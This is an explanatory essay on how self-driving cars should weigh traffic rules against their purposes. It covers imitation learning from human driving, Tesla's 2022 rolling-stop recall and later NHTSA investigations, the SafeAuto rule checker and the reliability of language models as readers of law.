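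One argument for the second order is that the driver in the other lane has done nothing wrong and shouldn't suffer for somebody else's mistake. But it also protects the manufacturer from liability by accepting a harder crash. A company should not choose the order alone. Censi and colleagues agree that engineers should not set the priorities for safety and liability, and want national or global regulations to do so after an informed public debate. Reed and colleagues' proposal for a publicly agreed goal function would give legislators a similar role.

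Neither the crowd's preferences nor the experts' ranking can provide this authority. Sixty-five experienced drivers can show what people like them consider reasonable, but they watched on a screen and bore none of the risk. A pedestrian afraid of cars on the pavement, or a cyclist coming round the bend, might rank the same rules differently. Helou and colleagues say they are not proposing their rulebook as the correct specification of driving behaviour.

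Legislators may not be able to rank every rule either. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 rules in about a dozen groups. A legislature could reasonably rank a dozen groups and set the few thresholds that would put people in serious danger if set badly, such as how clear a view a car needs before it enters the oncoming lane. Developers could then settle the rest, including how much room to leave farm animals.

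## Learning judgement from human driving and from language models

Learner drivers develop judgement, such as how much room to leave a cow, by watching other drivers and practising rather than by being given a ranking of 200 rules. Some developers hope that a car can acquire the same judgement from recordings of people driving. Prakken quotes a 2016 Google report about giving cars basic abilities, such as detecting other road users, and then "lots of practice in a wide range of situations". If this works, a car could learn when a rule's purpose gives no reason to follow its wording, without being told what that purpose is.

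Prakken suspects that training very advanced machines, such as robots that have to cope with daily life, might amount to solving the notorious problem of giving computers common sense. Training may be realistic for simpler machines, but he leaves open whether self-driving cars are simple enough.

### How a model learns from drivers

Engineers record what a car's cameras capture and what its driver does with the wheel and pedals. Training then repeats these steps:

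1. The model receives a few seconds of a recording and predicts what the driver did next.
2. A formula called the loss measures how far the prediction was from what she did.
3. A program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss.

Engineers then test the model on recordings that they kept out of the training.

No traffic rule appears in the loss, which rewards only resemblance to the driver. Suppose the recordings include 1,000 approaches to stop signs at empty junctions. Drivers stopped in 300 of them and rolled through at 3 mph in the other 700. If the model gives rolling a probability of *p*, its average loss is

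*−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)*

which is lowest when *p* is 0.7. So the better the training works, the more exactly the model reproduces the drivers' rate of rolling stops. If the car always takes the most probable action, it does worse than the drivers and rolls through every time.

The model learns sensible departures from the rules in the same way. If drivers often cross a solid line to pass a stationary van when they can see far enough ahead, predicting a crossing in such scenes reduces the loss. The model may then also predict a crossing when a cow blocks the lane, because the two scenes are alike in the respects that mattered to the drivers. The great attraction of training is that developers don't have to foresee each kind of obstacle.

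But the recordings don't show why drivers did what they did. People may roll through a stop sign because they see no traffic coming or because they see no police. At most empty junctions both are true, so a model that has learned the purpose of the sign and one that has learned the habits of the police would fit the data equally well. At a junction where a hedge hides oncoming traffic and no police are in sight, the first model would stop and the second would roll through. Developers can test for this difference if they think of it.

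Some of drivers' reasons are also missing from the recordings. A driver may have crossed the line because a recovery worker shouted that the road was clear, and a model trained only on camera footage would learn to cross even when nobody has said it is clear. Recordings also contain few examples of rare scenes. If a car meets a blocked lane once in 50,000 miles, a million miles of recordings contain only 20 examples, and few of those will involve a blind bend.

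### Cleaning the data

A developer could delete every unlawful act from the recordings. The car would then learn to stop at stop signs, but where the code has no exception for stationary vehicles, it would also learn to wait behind the van, because she would have deleted the sensible crossings along with the careless ones. To keep the sensible ones, she would need a way to tell them apart, and the training was supposed to make that unnecessary.

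She could ask people to label each crossing. This would work better than writing a rule, because people can often recognise a sensible crossing without being able to define one. The car would then inherit the labellers' judgement instead of the drivers', so it would matter a good deal who the labellers were and whether they had ever cycled round that bend.

The measure of success matters as much as the data. Sumability's *Tesla's AI Drives Itself With Neural Network*, a second-hand summary of a book excerpt, describes a version of Tesla's software that learned from millions of examples of human driving. Engineers reportedly tracked how many miles it drove without a person intervening. The summary is weak evidence about Tesla's methods, but the problem with this measure doesn't depend on whether Tesla used it. A driver who rolls through stop signs will not intervene when the car does the same,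 but she may well intervene if it makes a full stop while somebody behind is hooting. Maximising miles between interventions therefore favours driving that the person in the seat tolerates, which may not be safe for pedestrians.

### The rolling-stop recall

In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because their software could pass a stop sign without stopping. The cars had a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance feature that a person must supervise at all times. This looks like a bad habit learned from people, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) shows that Tesla's engineers had designed it. The car would roll through a junction only if:

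- the driver had switched the function on
- every road into the junction had a stop sign
- the car was travelling below 5.6 mph
- it detected no relevant moving cars nearby
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby
- visibility was sufficient
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Otherwise it came to a complete stop. These conditions are a reasonable attempt to write down when the purpose of a stop sign gives no reason to stop. At 5.6 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes hard can stop in less than 2 metres. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, maintained that "there were no safety issues", since the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only with a clear view. NHTSA pointed to the federal ban on selling vehicles with safety defects.

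Musk's defence assumes that the car's view was as clear as the software computed. A full stop gives sensors and people a second chance to detect a cyclist they missed, which matters most when the software has wrongly classified the junction as empty. No one with authority over the stop sign had agreed to the exception either.

A blog post, 4brad's *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* (2022), objected to the regulator's use of this power. In the comments, its author pointed out that many countries rarely use stop signs, mostly use give-way signs instead, and have better safety records than the United States. Safety records differ for many reasons, so the comparison doesn't show that stop signs are to blame. If he is right, the remedy is to replace the signs, which would help human drivers too.

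The recall shows how easily a company can correct a written exception. Because the seven conditions were written down, regulators could discuss them with Tesla, which they did on 10 and 19 January. Tesla decided to withdraw the function on 20 January, and a single software release disabled it without changing how the car handled red lights or roundabouts. If a car had learned to roll through stop signs from recordings, there would be no list of conditions for regulators to discuss and no separate function to disable.

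### What regulators have found since

Tesla recalled its FSD test software again in 2023. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, some manoeuvres could "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs", such as going straight on from a turn-only lane. Grouping laws with customs obscures a problem for any system that learns from people, because the two can conflict, as when the local custom at a stop sign may be to break the law.

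On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened a broader investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most of the incidents involved cars entering a junction against a red light or moving into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. In six cases a car ran a red light and collided with other vehicles in the junction. Some drivers complained that cars had crossed a double yellow line while going straight ahead.

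The agency relied largely on complaints, so its total does not measure how often such breaches happen. The agency also does not attribute them to imitation. Some of the cars stopped completely at a red light and then drove into the junction before the light changed. People often roll through stop signs, but few wait at a red light and then drive into crossing traffic, so imitation is a poor explanation. It is at least as likely that the cars misread the signal, and some drivers reported that their screens showed the wrong colour.

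NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (December 2025) told Tesla that investigators would assess whether FSD detects signals, signs and lane markings accurately and whether it responds to them appropriately. Detection and response are harder to separate in a learned system. If one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, the software may have no step that records "red light" before the car proceeds.

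FSD requires supervision, so its failures are also failures of a person to intervene, but the record now includes more than supervised driving. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petitioner's allegation that Tesla's robotaxis, of which there are about 1,000, speed in these zones. NHTSA opened a file on 9 October 2026 to decide whether to investigate, based on four reported incidents and no crashes. Even if the allegation is true, the cars could have copied speeding drivers, missed the sign or misjudged whether the zone was active.

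Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a separate investigation of FSD, which is about poor visibility from glare, dust and other causes, not whether the cars obey traffic law. The article also reports that a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in California on 13 October 2026 and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD on, but investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on.

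### Language models on the road

A model trained on driving learns only what drivers did, not why. A large language model learns from text, including traffic codes, driving manuals and explanations of what road markings are for, so it could in principle supply the reasons. Multimodal models also accept images and video. Engineers have used such models to find the relevant law, reason about the scene and propose an action, which a separate program can check.

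Manas and colleagues describe a system by Cai and colleagues that does the first two of these jobs. As the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, a retrieval program finds the provision on school buses. The language model applies it to the scene and sends the planner a recommendation to stop, with an explanation in ordinary language. The system also separates binding rules from advice, much as the British Highway Code does with "MUST" and "should". The Chinese system that Jian and colleagues tested in 2026 also retrieves provisions while the car is driving.

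Retrieval adapts to changes in the law more easily than training does, because the text of the law stays outside the model. A developer can replace one provision, or load another country's code at the border, without retraining the model. But the model still has to follow the text. *SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that putting traffic rules into a model's instructions is not enough, because language models sometimes make things up and may still propose something illegal.

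Their system therefore checks each proposal against written rules:

1. The language model receives video, the car's recent movements and examples of similar past drives, and proposes an action in words, such as slowing down to stop.
2. Another program detects traffic lights and signs.
3. The checker compares the proposal with a set of weighted rules, partly based on California's handbook for drivers, and computes the most probable correct action.
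4. If that action contradicts the proposal, it replaces the proposal, and the language model answers again.

The checker is a Markov logic network, in which satisfying a rule of weight *w* multiplies an action's relative probability by *e^w*. Suppose the car is at a stop sign, the rule about stop signs has a weight of 3, and the rule that favours the language model's proposal has a weight of 1. If the model proposes to accelerate, slowing down is *e²* (about 7.4) times as probable as accelerating, so the checker overrides the proposal. If the weights were swapped, the car would accelerate.

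A weight therefore expresses a presumption. But Zhang and colleagues trained the weights partly on recorded human driving, with simulated scenes to cover rare dangers. If the recorded drivers often ignore a rule, training can lower its weight, and their habits then influence both the checker and the model it checks.

### What SafeAuto's scores measure

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 2,123 test conversations from BDD-X and 685 from DriveLM, two collections of recorded drives. The table gives the percentage of proposed actions that broke a traffic rule.

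| Version | BDD-X | DriveLM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on the driving data | 11.64 | 1.03 |
| With a better method for learning numbers | 8.44 | 1.46 |
| With similar past drives as well | 5.90 | 1.03 |
| With the checker as well | 4.50 | 0.75 |

On BDD-X, the rate fell by about 7.1 percentage points, of which the checker contributed 1.4. Most of the improvement came from better training and better examples. On DriveLM, the checker's contribution was about two of 685 conversations.

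The researchers also measured how often the proposed action matched the driver's. Adding similar past drives raised the match rate from 62 to 91 per cent, and the checker raised it to 92 per cent. But this measure treats whatever the driver did as correct, so copying a driver's rolling stop counts as a correct answer.

The rules are looser than they sound. Of the 35 formulas for BDD-X, only ten concern a traffic light or sign. Nine link the next action to what the car has just been doing, and 16 favour whatever the language model proposed. The formula for stop signs is satisfied if the car stops *or slows down*, so a rolling stop complies with it. The formula for a solid red light, which has the highest weight of all, forbids accelerating, passing on the left and yielding, but not driving on at a steady speed.

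This probably happened because each formula applies to a single moment. Fifty metres before a stop sign, slowing down is the right behaviour. To require the car to stop before it enters the junction, the formula would need an operator for time, such as *until* in temporal logic. If the researchers counted breaches with these same formulas, as seems likely, their figures leave out the common human habit of slowing down for a stop sign without stopping.

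The system also never drove but only predicted the next step of drives that people had already completed. A bad prediction therefore didn't affect the next frame, which showed the road as the human driver had left it. The checker changed the action the system described in words but hardly affected the average accuracy of its predicted speed and direction. A few important corrections might not show up in that average, but it gives no evidence that the car would have braked.

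SafeAuto used language models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones would probably describe the scenes better. But a better model would not fix the stop-sign formula, and it would not help with the broken-down van, because none of the 35 formulas mentions a centre line.

### Are language models good readers of rules?

A car that relies on a language model to interpret the law needs answers that do not change with the phrasing of the question. In *Not Ready for the Bench*, Purushothama, Min, Waldon and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are this consistent in legal interpretation generally, because some American judges and scholars had begun to consult them about what ordinary words mean. Changing the format of a question could lead a model to a very different conclusion. The models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's judgements, and the correlation varied widely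 between models and between versions of the question.

The study was not about traffic rules, and unlike a judge, a planner can use the same wording every time. This would make the answers more consistent without making them right. If "May the car cross the line?" and "Must the car wait?" both get the answer yes, whether the car passes the van or waits depends on which question the developer chose. It would be better to ask both and treat a contradiction as a sign of doubt, in which case the car waits or contacts a person.

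Another possibility is to model people's judgements about rule-breaking directly. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) did this in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, using the rule against jumping a queue. They asked people whether jumping the queue was acceptable in a range of situations and found that the answers depended on the circumstances. They then represented these judgements in a structure of preferences that a machine could use.

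A queue is a good comparison for the road because its rule also coordinates strangers and most people can think of exceptions to it. The method also produces something a person can inspect. A version for solid lines might include the length of the wait, the view ahead and who bears the risk, and a regulator could object to any of these. But the stakes are very different. Someone who wrongly jumps a queue delays others by a few minutes, and people who are relaxed about that may not want cars to make similar exceptions when there is oncoming traffic. Settling this would require asking people, preferably including cyclists, about roads specifically.

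### Harder to check, explain and correct

A learned judgement may well be right more often than a written exception. Tesla's seven conditions treated a 30 mph road differently from a 35 mph road, whereas a trained model could consider the speed of the traffic, the width of the junction and a child on a scooter together. But a learned judgement has disadvantages when somebody has to rely on it or change it.

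Testing rare decisions takes a long time. If a car passes *n* obstructions without pulling out wrongly, the true rate of wrong decisions is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 passes without a mistake. At one obstruction every 50,000 miles, that takes 1.5 billion miles, or more than 14 years for a fleet that drives two million miles a week, and the company will have replaced the software many times by then.

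Simulation is much faster, but its results are only as reliable as the simulated drivers are realistic. Prakken suggests using court cases to produce test situations, which would at least include scenes that caused trouble before. Mathematical proof is of limited help. Manas and colleagues describe a method that checks whether small changes in the input could change the output of a system combining a neural network with logical rules. An exact check is too slow for large systems, so the method approximates. It can show that a little noise in the image will not change the car's decision to cross, but it cannot show that crossing was sensible.

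Type approval has the same problem. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page about approval of FSD in Europe, lists the ways in which the software does not fit the UN regulation on driver assistance, starting with neural-network learning. The company also cautions that its safety comparisons are observational and do not establish cause.

Correcting one habit can disturb others, because the same parameters affect every decision. In a small example from SafeAuto, a new method for learning numbers was meant to improve predictions of speed and direction. It reduced rule-breaking on BDD-X but increased it on DriveLM. Fixing a problem in one place also doesn't show that it is fixed elsewhere. NHTSA found that several FSD incidents had happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there, but the cars may still fail to stop at similar junctions.

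Prakken replies that a car needs to explain itself less than a judge does, because its main task is to behave lawfully. Good driving matters more to a passenger than good explanations. SafeAuto also shows that good actions don't always come with good explanations. Its actions matched the human descriptions better than an earlier system's did, but its reasons matched less well. Both scores measure only similarity to what a person wrote.

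Prakken's reply is much stronger for ordinary driving than for deliberate departures from a rule. Nobody needs a car's reasons for keeping to its lane or stopping at red lights. But if it crosses a solid line and hits someone, the court will want to know whether it had checked the oncoming lane, and a log file may contain millions of internal values that don't show this. Investigators could learn more by replaying the scene with one thing changed. If they add an oncoming lorry 60 metres away and the software still pulls out, they have shown that it would have done so even with a lorry coming, which no verbal explanation could establish. They need the company's cooperation and the exact version of the software to run this test.

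### A checker around a learned planner

Developers can also keep the learned planner and add a formal checker, as SafeAuto does in a simple form. The planner proposes a path, and the checker rejects any path that breaks a written limit. A regulator can read the limits, and a developer can change one without retraining the planner.

The protection depends on how independent the checker is of the planner. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous crossing at one in 1,000 obstructions and the checker catches 95 per cent of these, so the car makes a dangerous crossing at one in 20,000. If half of the planner's errors occur because the detection software missed an oncoming vehicle, a checker that uses the same software can't catch those, and the rate rises to about one in 1,900. Giving the checker a second sensor system may therefore add more protection than a longer list of rules.

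The checker's limits determine how much of the learned judgement the car can use. If the checker enforces every rule as written, it rejects the path round the van, and the car waits however good its judgement is. If it accepts any departure that the planner rates highly, it adds nothing to the planner's own judgement. The 150 metres of clear view from the earlier ranking of rules would be a reasonable limit between the two. The planner would still judge when to pull out, how fast to go and how much room to leave in case the van's driver steps into the road.

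Such limits matter less when the learned behaviour is more cautious than the rules require. Prakken wants researchers to concentrate on careful, anticipatory driving instead of dilemmas about whom to hit, and recordings of good drivers contain many examples of such driving. Good drivers slow down beside a bus stop or when a ball rolls into the road. A car that copies them breaks no rule unless it holds up traffic unreasonably, and slowing down unnecessarily usually delays it by a few seconds.
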